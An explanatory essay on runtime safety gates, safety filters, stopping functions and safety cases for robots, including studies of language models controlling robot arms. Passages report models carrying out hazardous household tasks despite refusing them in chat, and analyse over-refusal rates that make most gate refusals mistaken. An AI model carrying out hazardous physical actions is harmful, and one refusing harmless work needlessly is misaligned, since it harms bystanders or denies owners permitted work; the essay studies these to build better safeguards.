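Suppose the robot's map shows three metres of clear floor. Since the last update, someone has left an empty pallet 0.6 m ahead, too low for the robot's range scanner to detect. The robot's position estimate is precise, so the software allows for an error of only 0.1 m. It calculates a worst-case clearance of 2.9 m, more than the 0.95 m needed, and the gate authorises the command.

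The true state is outside U because the software measured the uncertainty of the robot's position but not the age of the map. This happens even though the arithmetic is correct, every sensor is working and the motors follow the command exactly. The robot needs 0.75 m to stop, not counting the safety margin, so it will hit the pallet even if another sensor detects the pallet at once.

Or's formal definition of a silent failure covers more than collisions. It sets an indicator F to 1 when

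ρ = authorise, and (M = 0 or V = 0)

M is 1 if the action would have passed the gate's checks in the true state, and V is 1 if the evidence was good enough to act on. A robot that drives on an out-of-date map and happens to meet nothing still fails, because V is 0. This is a sensible way to count, because counting only collisions would give the gate credit for luck. Nobody can calculate M during operation, though, since the robot does not know the true state. A simulator can supply the true state, and an investigation can sometimes reconstruct it afterwards.

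V is more practical. An engineer could require that floor counts as clear only if a sensor has observed it within the last half second. The low pallet would then lie on unobserved floor, the reliable clearance would drop to almost nothing, and the robot would slow down or stop. It would also slow down or stop in many places where the floor was clear.

A check can miss a hazard even when its observations are current. Tsai and colleagues describe a household robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher, so the action passes a collision check, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. The software had current images but did not represent the cord's effect. They point out that a passed check shows only that an action was acceptable under one representation, on one set of evidence, at one time.

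The lamp is a thought experiment, but Tsai and colleagues also cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that derived its safety boundaries from camera images. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing a boundary, not from crossing a correct one. If that pattern holds more widely, improving how robots read situations and place boundaries will help more than enforcing those boundaries more reliably.

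### Violations that begin after permission

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built a gate that checks requests for named skills, such as grasping an object, rather than raw motor commands. Each skill has a file that lists its required permissions, its risk level and whether the robot can reverse it. They tested the gate in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base.

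Several arrangements each went through 1,000 randomised trials. In half of the trials, the robot's planning software requested something it had no permission to do, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, the action was permissible at the start, but then the force or speed rose too high, a person came near, or the robot strayed into the wrong zone. "Unsafe continuation" in the table means that the robot carried on after such a change.

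| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Later violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked once | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Screening modelled on two earlier systems | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% and 38.3% |
| Full gate with monitoring | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

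Screening before the start intercepted as many unauthorised actions as the full gate did, but it caught none of the later violations, which had not yet arisen when it ran. A four-second grasp can be permissible at the start and dangerous two seconds later, when someone leans in to help. That result was inevitable because Qin and colleagues gave the screening-only designs no way to monitor actions in progress. They also rebuilt the two earlier systems themselves, so the table compares types of design and provides little evidence about the original products.

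A single check can miss more the longer its permission lasts. A gate that authorises a whole grasp needs a separate monitor for the seconds that follow. A gate that checks a new command every few milliseconds already does much of that monitoring, and is similar to the continuous filters that limit a robot's speed and force.

The detection rate of 61.3% largely reflects a probability the researchers chose, rather than how well the gate detects violations. Their software detected each violation with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on which of four environments the trial used, and these average 0.6. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report a sweep of the setting from 0 to 1, in which detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. The sweep shows that the software responds to the setting, but not what detection probability a real camera or force sensor would achieve.

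The fall in unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2% is also hard to interpret. Detected violations and unsafe continuations add up to 83.5%, which leaves 16.5% of cases in neither group. In the sweep, unsafe continuation was only 79.6% when the detection probability was zero, compared with 100% when the monitor was removed. Some of the fall therefore seems to come from something other than detection.

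The most worrying result is that the gate detected people nearby in only 24.8% of cases, because it monitored for them in just one of the four environments, the one designated as shared with humans. Qin and colleagues call this a matter of calibration. But a visitor who walks into a supposedly empty area is at particular risk because nobody has planned for them, and an area's designation as empty can go out of date.

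The gate allowed all 493 legitimate requests and failed to block 17 of the 507 unauthorised ones. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of false alarms to their simulation, which clearly separated permitted from forbidden actions, and they expect the gate to refuse some legitimate requests in real use.

They also tested the part of the gate that waits for human approval. In the shared environment, the software blocked every medium-risk or high-risk request that lacked approval when this part was in place, and let them all through when it was removed. The software drew the approvals at random, so no person took part. The test confirms that the approval check works, which is necessary, but an inattentive supervisor could still approve a bad request.

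Simple rules can probably be checked fast enough. In the simulation, the checks before each action took less than a microsecond. Qin and colleagues expect communication between software components on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is well within an arm's typical control cycle of one to ten milliseconds. If the gate crashes, their design halts all actions. They acknowledge that this could itself cause a failure when timing is critical.

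The reliance on named skills is a more serious restriction, because a vision-language-action model may output joint positions directly, without requesting "grasp the glass". Qin and colleagues accept that a gate would then have to limit speeds and workspace. It could still keep the arm out of a forbidden area, but the commands it checked would no longer identify the object the robot was about to pick up.

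### An action check for general-purpose models

Developers have begun to connect general-purpose AI models to robots through software that checks the models' commands. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four such models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) on RoboColiseum, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. They built control software called Agent2Act, which links the models to the benchmark and includes such a check.

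At each turn, the model proposes candidate arm positions and gripper commands, and predicts the resulting observation. Agent2Act checks whether each candidate follows the required format and is kinematically feasible, which broadly means that the joints can produce the movement. It then carries out the highest-ranked candidate that passes. If none passes, it returns the reasons to the model, which tries again. After a limited movement, the model receives new images, so it never acts for long on an old view. The software logs the proposal, the issued command and the observed outcome separately.

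This check covers physical feasibility and a good part of the record, but not meaning, site rules or the reliability of the images. That is a reasonable choice in a simulator, but the results show that a feasible command is little guarantee of success. All four models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept trying and failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps, even though the arm could evidently make those movements.

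Poor images are more relevant to safety. When Huang and colleagues dropped camera frames, obscured lenses and added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell by 0.77 from a baseline of 0.955, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 0.20 from 0.966. A kinematic feasibility check does not test whether the model has identified the right object, so a badly mistaken command can pass as easily as a good one. A gate that checks a real robot's actions would have to test the images separately.

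Telling the model why a proposal was refused helps when the robot's arm cannot reach the target. It is riskier when the check is for danger and can make mistakes, because the model may revise an unsafe proposal until one version passes. If a gate wrongly passes 4% of unsafe proposals and the model submits 20 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, assuming the errors are independent. Limiting retries and then referring the decision to a person would reduce that chance.

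### Whether models recognise a harmful action

Some hazards, such as the bleach in the kitchen, depend on what an object is and its context. The gate needs a model that can interpret the scene to catch them. This model can miss a hazard or refuse a harmless request.

The best-known early results were poor. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench as a set of 750 tasks in simulated homes, 450 of them hazardous. In the original 2024 tests, which used models now several generations old, language-model agents rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) adds that one agent based on GPT-4 refused 7% and brought about the hazardous result in 51%.

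A newer experiment had very different results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a 2026 study by Grover in which a model received the opening camera images of a task and had to accept or refuse the task before any movement. It refused all 15 hazardous requests and accepted all 15 harmless ones. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small. A model that missed 18% of such hazards would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 15, and the same calculation applies to needless refusals.

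A model that refuses a hazardous request in chat may still carry it out when it controls a robot arm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares refusals of five hazardous tasks in text, in simulation and on a real robot. In one task, the model is told to put a can on a burner, and the can contains compressed air. The paper concludes that refusal does not carry over to robot control. If so, a gate should separately ask a model whether an action is hazardous before the robot moves, rather than rely on the controlling model to stop itself. Deliberate attacks can also make language-controlled robots take harmful actions, which is another reason to keep the check independent.

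A question asked at the start of a task cannot cover hazards that arise halfway through. IS-Bench, which the same taxonomy describes, therefore tests whether an agent takes precautions at the right point in a task. It includes 161 household scenarios with 388 risks. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests the underlying judgement more directly. According to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), its scenarios draw on injury reports from about 100 American emergency departments, which AI models turned into text, images and video. Some questions also set a limit for the robot, such as not lifting more than 20 kilograms. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model was better than its predecessor at recognising risks and identifying when to intervene, but Google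 DeepMind developed both the model and the test.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, ASIMOV-2.0 showed that models did better with text than with video, that no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and that small models running on the robot scored below large ones in the cloud. The weaknesses in video and in small models matter for a gate because it has to work from cameras, and only the small models can answer without a network delay. The limits of the body are easier to deal with, since an engineer can write a 20-kilogram maximum into the feasibility check instead of relying on a language model. Google DeepMind released a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* considers that test necessary but not sufficient, because it does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

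Developers can also train the policy itself to refuse hazardous tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) tested this on a physical arm controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model. Training on harmless tasks alone also enabled the arm to carry out closely matched hazardous ones, such as mixing the wrong cleaning products. It completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. Adding examples of refusal to the training reduced hazardous completions to 0.4%, while success on harmless tasks was 47.4%.

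Those averages suggest that the added caution did not reduce performance overall, but success rates rose on some tasks and fell on others. Success at the harmless version of a task about throwing things away fell from 42% to 35%, and at a handover from 89% to 83%, while a task involving a cigarette improved from 37% to 55%. A success rate cannot show whether the robot refused or tried and failed. *HazardArena* likewise warns that a low completion rate on hazardous tasks does not by itself prove that the robot refused. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses a stricter method, which counts a refusal as correct only if the system also gives the right reason, and also measures success on ordinary tasks.

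Needless refusals matter because most instructions are harmless. Suppose that one household instruction in a thousand is hazardous, and that a gate stops 90% of the hazardous ones and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 instructions, it would stop on average 0.9 hazardous ones and about 50 harmless ones, so some 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. The owner would soon learn to override it. For even half of the refusals to be justified, the gate would have to refuse fewer than 0.1% of harmless instructions. A tester would need roughly 3,000 harmless instructions without a single refusal to demonstrate that with 95% confidence, whereas Grover's study had 15.

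## Limiting and stopping a robot in motion

People and loads can move after a runtime gate has approved a command, and the controller can fail. A robot therefore needs mechanisms that limit its motion for as long as it moves.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which such a mechanism saved an aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Auto GCAS system then detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Requiring permission for the turn could not have prevented this, because the pilot was conscious when the turn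 began.

### A backup controller that takes over

Auto GCAS uses an arrangement called Simplex, which has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In the F-16, the pilot was the unverified controller, and in a robot it would be the learned policy.

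The software must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time. At each step, the software therefore predicts the state the proposed command would lead to. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

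The pallet robot's backup could simply apply the brakes, which stop the robot from 1.2 m/s in 0.45 m. If the software makes ten decisions a second, the robot travels 0.12 m between decisions. The backup must therefore take over once the clear distance falls below 0.57 m plus an allowance for delays.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying such a mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when that controller changes. This helps greatly with learned policies, which developers retrain often. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. A faulty range sensor can give the backup false readings too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception. It warns that duplicate components can share a fault, which is a reason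 to combine different algorithms or types of sensor.

For a complicated machine, even the backup may be too hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that verification. The backup proposes a complete path to a safe state, and the software checks the path before relying on it. If the backup later fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

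Engineers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the immediate danger has passed, control may switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out actuators and feels abrupt to passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Its developers were seriously concerned about unnecessary interventions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up once the pilots felt uncomfortable, and concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery should start less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

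### The nearest permitted command

A safety filter leaves the policy in control and corrects its commands. If the policy proposes a command u_policy, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to the safety condition

If the proposed command already meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. The condition often comes from a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define as follows. A function h measures how far the system is from the edge of its safe states. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The rate of change of h, written ḣ, must satisfy:

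ḣ ≥ −αh

Ames and colleagues allow the right-hand side to use any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. The version here uses a constant gain α, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) does. This condition lets the robot approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall any further.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is the distance between them, then:

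h = d − 0.5

If the robot approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks by v metres every second, so ḣ = −v. Substituting this into the condition gives −v ≥ −αh, or:

v ≤ αh

With a gain α of 1 per second, the robot's speed in metres per second may not exceed the value of h in metres. At 1.5 m from the person, h is 1.0 m and the speed limit is 1.0 m/s. At 0.9 m, the limit is 0.4 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.2 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. If the robot always drives at the limit, h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Three seconds after starting from 1.5 m, the robot would be 0.55 m from the person and almost stationary.

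Hobbs and colleagues simulated Simplex and filters on a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle. The Simplex versions jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while the filters slowed the vehicle gradually and kept slightly further from the limit. Hobbs and colleagues argue that filters avoid rapid switching but need more computation. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists such switching, or chattering, among the drawbacks of filters, and favours Simplex for machines with little computing power.

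### What breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the robot's sensor measures the true distance, d, accurately. If the sensor overestimates d by 0.3 m, the filter calculates h as d + 0.3 − 0.5 and permits speeds up to d − 0.2.

| True distance | Speed limit with a correct measurement | Speed limit with the overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
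| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | Must back away at 0.3 m/s | 0 |

The robot is still moving at 0.3 m/s when it reaches the edge of the safe region. If it starts 1.5 m away and always drives at the limit, it crosses the edge after about 1.5 seconds and ends up 0.2 m from the person. Overestimating the distance by more than half a metre would let it hit them. The h that the filter computes stays positive throughout the approach, so the robot would appear from the log to have obeyed the rule. As Or notes, a barrier function does not by itself determine whether the state estimate is valid.

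If the error never exceeds 0.3 m, an engineer can restore the guarantee by applying the worst-case rule and setting the minimum distance at 0.8 m. The robot then stops earlier than necessary when the sensor is accurate.

The filter also needs a correct model of how the distance changes. If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, then ḣ = −v − w and the limit becomes:

v ≤ αh − w

If a person 0.9 m away approaches at 1 m/s, the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to retreat. A filter that treats the person as stationary would let the robot advance at 0.4 m/s.

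Ames and colleagues note that a robot pushed out of the safe region by noise or model errors will return to it, because the condition forces h to rise whenever h is negative. This is useful if the robot has crossed a painted line, but less so if a person was on the other side, since the robot may already have hit them. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under continuing disturbances, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged version of the safe region. For example, a robot that always moves forward 0.1 m/s faster than commanded would settle 0.1 m past the edge, or 0.4 m from the person.

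The derivation also assumes that the motors produce the commanded speed at once. A gain of 4 per second would permit 4 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, but the pallet robot needs 5 m to brake from that speed. A gain of 1 per second would permit 1 m/s at the same distance, and the braking distance would be about 0.3 m. The engineer therefore has to choose a gain that suits the brakes or use a barrier function that includes the braking distance.

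### Safety-rated stops in industrial robots

Industrial robots have long had stopping functions that don't depend on the program controlling the task. A protective stop starts automatically, for example when a person breaks a light beam at the entrance to the robot's work area. The robot can usually continue its program once the area is clear. A person who sees danger can trigger an emergency stop by pressing a red button. Someone must then reset the button, and the reset alone must not restart the robot.

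An enabling device protects a technician who has to work near a robot that can still move. It is typically a hand-held switch with three positions, and the robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

Speed and separation monitoring lets people and robots share a space without a fence. The robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance from anyone nearby. A simplified form of the usual calculation is:

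S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s its stopping time, B its braking distance, and C an allowance for measurement error and an outstretched arm. For example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s, then takes 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. With an allowance of 0.2 m, the minimum distance is 1.09 m. The person's movement accounts for 0.64 m of that, which a filter that treats people as stationary would leave out.

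The standard ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of these functions by performance level, from a to e. For level d, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. Such a failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a relay sticks and keeps the motors powered. It causes an injury only if someone needs the function before a technician repairs it. At the limit for level d, a robot running continuously would have one dangerous failure in about 114 years on average, but a fleet of 1,000 would have almost nine a year.

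The probability covers random hardware failures. The standard also sets requirements for software and for resistance to design errors, but even a low failure rate doesn't mean that the designers chose the right function. If they assumed that people approach at walking pace, the robot may stop too late when someone runs toward it, even if every component works.

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced in February that an arm able to work without a fence had been certified for 47 safety functions, all at level d. The company claims it is the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with such a certificate. The arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, which can reach 10 m/s. At full speed it would travel a metre, more than its 90 cm reach, in a tenth of a second, so it must either react much faster than that or slow down well before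 anyone comes close.

A level d rating is strong evidence that the arm's protective functions will work when someone needs them. These functions monitor only quantities such as distance, speed and force, so the rating is not evidence that the arm's task is sensible. For example, a certified arm can put the wrong label on a medicine bottle while moving at a safe speed.

### Testing a verified stop

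In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a stop function to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, and checked it using both mathematical proof and tests. The robot ran on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many developers use to connect a robot's software components. It navigated using standard software packages rather than a vision-language-action model, but those packages still relied on estimates that can be wrong.

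A separate program monitored the distances from a laser scanner, and its only rule was to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle was within 5 cm. An intermediate program normally passed the navigation commands to the wheels. When it received a stop signal, it replaced those commands with a speed of zero.

The researchers used a model checker to examine every possible run of the safety program. It confirmed this formula, in which G means always and F means eventually:

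G(too_close → F stopped)

This formula is weaker than the original rule because "immediately" became "eventually", as the model checker could not handle deadlines. Its two terms also refer to facts stored in the program's memory, not to the robot. As soon as the program sends the stop signal, it records that the robot has stopped, so the formula would hold even if the wheels kept turning. A second proof showed that a simplified model of the intermediate program outputs zero speed whenever a stop request is active.

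In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. It often came so close to walls and objects that the safety program stopped it. Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot's path out of unsafe areas, but the stop still triggered several times. They conclude that the stop function is effective and necessary. The repeated triggers also show that the navigation software was poorly suited to the space. A stop function that triggers often also has to be more reliable, because each trigger is another chance for a fault to cause a collision.

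In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes during a run. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within 5 cm. The researchers do not report how many trials they ran, how fast the robot was moving or how far it travelled before it stopped. With the pallet robot's brakes, a robot could stop within 5 cm only from 0.4 m/s or less, even if it reacted instantly.

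Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover reaction time, sensor errors, delayed messages or faulty motors, and do not show that the robot as a whole is safe. The safety program and the navigation software shared a laser scanner and a computer, although the design calls for separate ones, so a single bad scan could have caused errors in both. Stopping does not always make the robot safe, since it may stop beside a hazard. The researchers would like a later version to guide the robot back to a door.

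### When stopping is dangerous

No single stopping response is safe for every robot, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests alternatives such as controlled retreat, stable support, reduced force and safe unloading. The table shows how they apply in four cases.

| Situation | What an immediate stop can do | Alternative | What the alternative requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in mid-step | The robot falls, perhaps onto someone | Finish the step, then settle into a stable crouch | Power, working balance control and clear floor |
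| Robot carrying a heavy or hot load | The load slides, spills or drops | Brake gently, keep the grip and put the load down | More stopping distance and a safe place for the load |
| Arm pressing a person against a table | The brakes lock and the person stays trapped | Reduce the force, then move away | Force sensing and a clear direction of retreat |
| Robot supporting a patient | The patient loses support | Hold still under power until help arrives | Reserve power and someone to call |

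These alternatives take longer than a plain stop and depend on more components. A developer would have to measure how often they succeed and how long they take on each robot, but simple physics indicates the margins.

An emergency stop normally ends with the power off, either at once or after controlled braking. A humanoid cannot balance without power, so pressing the button could cause the fall the operator wanted to prevent. A humanoid that freezes in mid-step falls roughly like a pole pivoting at its base. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a lean of 2 degrees past the balance point grows to 20 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. A standard for robots that need active control to stay upright is still in preparation.

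A robot's load limits how hard it can brake. If the coefficient of friction between a box and the forks is 0.2, the box starts to slide when the robot decelerates at more than about 2 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² would shorten the pallet robot's stop from 0.45 m to 0.24 m, but could throw the box off. If a person is 0.3 m ahead, the harder stop is probably the better choice, provided the box is light and low. If the load is a pan of boiling oil, the better choice is much less clear. It is safer to avoid this choice by driving more slowly whenever the load is dangerous.

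Contact with a person is harder to plan for because the safe direction to move the arm depends on how the person is trapped. Reversing the arm along its path will often free them, but it could also drag a sleeve or a hand. If the arm loses all power, gravity may press it harder against them. People nearby therefore also need a way to move the joints by hand when the motors are off.

Aircraft engineers have long had to plan for machines that cannot simply stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that put a fixed-wing aircraft into a circling pattern or a spacecraft into a safe orbit, where it can stay while someone decides what to do next. Moving into a safe state can itself be dangerous, so Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. Similarly, a robot attached to another machine may have to detach before it retreats.

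For a humanoid, the waiting position might be a crouch, but the robot has to balance all the way down. Simplex normally requires a backup that engineers have verified. The balance layer of Figure's Helix 02 is a learned network, so a fallback that used it would depend on a learned component just when another part of the robot had failed. The developer would need either a separate balance controller that engineers can verify or a checked path to the crouch, available throughout every step. Until the robot has one of these, the safest protection against a fall is to keep people further away than the robot is tall.

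## How a safety case connects tests to a claim of safety

A braking test on the pallet robot measures how far it travels once the brakes engage. To connect that result to a claim of safety, the safety case must also show that the robot will detect a person in time to brake and that the test floor was like the floor in the aisle.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, starts its safety case with the claim that its vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It then divides this claim into narrower ones that test results, reviews or audits can support.

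Those results are the evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from them to the claim. If a robot stopped in time in 200 trials, the argument has to include reasons why those trials are a good guide to how it will behave in the aisle where it will work. An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but does not prove, such as that no children enter the warehouse. Counter-evidence is any result that makes a claim less likely to be true. A single near miss can outweigh months of uneventful driving if it shows that the software does not recognise a kneeling person.

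Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* also separates product evidence from process evidence. For a braking test, the product evidence would be the measured stopping distances. The process evidence would show that someone had calibrated the instrument and that a second engineer had reviewed the results.

Engineers often draw the whole argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A claim with nothing underneath it is then easy to spot.

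### A safety case for one aisle

Suppose the main claim is that the pallet robot does not hit people in aisle 12. Testing cannot show that this never happens, so a real safety case would set a tolerable rate of collisions. It would also specify the software version, the heaviest load and the top speed, here 1.2 m/s. The claim covers only collisions, so it could be true even if the robot blocked a fire exit.

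An engineer could divide the claim into four parts, the first of which concerns detection. The separation formula for industrial robots gives a minimum distance of 2.55 m for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, using the pallet robot's delay and braking figures and a margin of 0.2 m. The engineer might therefore require the robot to detect anyone in view within 3 m.

The decision claim is that the software starts the brakes within 0.25 seconds. The braking claim is that the robot then stops within 0.45 m, even with a full load. The operating-domain claim is that the robot drives only in conditions where the other claims hold, and responds safely when conditions change.

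| Claim | Analysis | Simulation | Laboratory or test aisle | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Blind spots, from the position of the sensors | Many postures, clothes and light levels, if simulated images resemble real ones | Dummies and volunteers in view of the real sensors | Late or missed detections in recordings |
| Decision | Proof that a detection always leads to a stop command | Thousands of approaches, including ones too dangerous to stage | Delay on the robot's own computer | Near misses and logs from the runtime gate |
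| Braking | Distance from speed and deceleration | Very little, since an engineer enters the friction value | Stops with a full load on the real floor | Changes in stopping distance as the brakes wear |
| Operating domain | Review of what the aisle can contain | Conditions at the edge of the domain, such as failing lights | Wet patches and dark aisles, staged on purpose | How often unlisted conditions occur |

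The braking claim depends mainly on physical tests. Simulation is most useful for the decision claim because the developer can vary the timing and direction of each approach. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reports that Aurora simulates millions of scenarios to study rare cases that would be impractical or unsafe to stage on a road.

Field data has the advantage of coming from the aisle where the robot works, but a year without a collision may only mean that few people walked there. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives limited exposure, cautious use and chance as reasons why a record without incidents may be weak evidence about risk.

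Even if all four claims are true, the robot can still hit someone. A stack can hide a worker from the robot at 3 m. If the worker then steps out 0.6 m ahead, the robot cannot stop in time, because it needs 0.75 m to stop from full speed. The engineer could prevent this by lowering the speed limit beside stacks. At 0.8 m/s, the robot travels 0.2 m before the brakes act and 0.2 m while braking, which leaves the 0.2 m margin. Better tests of the four claims would not have exposed the problem, because it lies in the argument that connects them.

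### What SACE and UL 4600 ask for

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is free guidance from the University of York on building safety cases for autonomous machines. It divides the main claim in two. The developer has to show that the machine is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and that it remains so if it leaves that context. For the pallet robot, this includes showing that it detects a wet floor, responds safely and returns safely to normal work. Tests run only on dry floors provide no evidence that it can do any of these things.

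The work has eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, specify how the machine should operate safely and turn this into detailed requirements. They then justify the design, look for failures the design could introduce, plan for operation outside the defined context and verify the result. If a later stage reveals a new hazard, they revise the earlier work.

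SACE requires a precise description of the operating context. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose developer lists "doors" without specifying the material, even though laser sensors may fail to detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too broad because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. In aisle 12, the description should include people who kneel or crouch. But every added detail multiplies the combinations to analyse, so engineers have to decide which differences could change the outcome.

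A hazardous scenario in SACE combines a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine. For example, the robot is passing a stack, a worker is kneeling behind it, and the robot decides to keep its speed. Engineers must show that they have reduced the risk from each scenario and argue that their list of scenarios is complete enough. SACE calls for separate confidence arguments of this kind at several important points.

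The SACE guidance covers work before deployment and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. It also leaves much of the simulation method to the developer. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) write that SACE encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. Alexander also co-wrote the SACE guidance.

UL 4600 is an American standard from Underwriters Laboratories for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires the developer to argue that a combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and safe public-road tests is adequate, both for the first vehicle and for every software update. According to UL (2023), the standard does not prescribe particular sensors or a minimum number of test miles.

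The standard also contains long lists of prompts, which are reminders of hazards and mistakes to consider. According to the scope statement reproduced by GlobalSpec, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the lists. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) used road vehicles as its example and did not specifically attempt to provide extensive prompts for other machines. The 2023 edition added trucks. The developer of a warehouse robot would still have to add hazards such as raised forks and people kneeling between pallets.

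A favourable UL 4600 assessment is better evidence that the required parts of a safety case exist than that the robot is safe. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the developer's own experts assess the technical substance, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The developer does not have to publish the case, so outsiders may be unable to check it. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* adds that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company.

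### Weighing simulated and real evidence

Suppose the developer has run 100,000 simulated approaches and 200 real ones, all without a collision. Which set is stronger evidence depends on the claim. The simulated runs can be highly relevant to whether the software decides to brake, but they provide almost no evidence about the brakes themselves if an engineer entered a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² into the simulator. The 200 real runs would be much better evidence of how the brakes perform. How many trials are needed to support a given failure rate is a separate statistical question.

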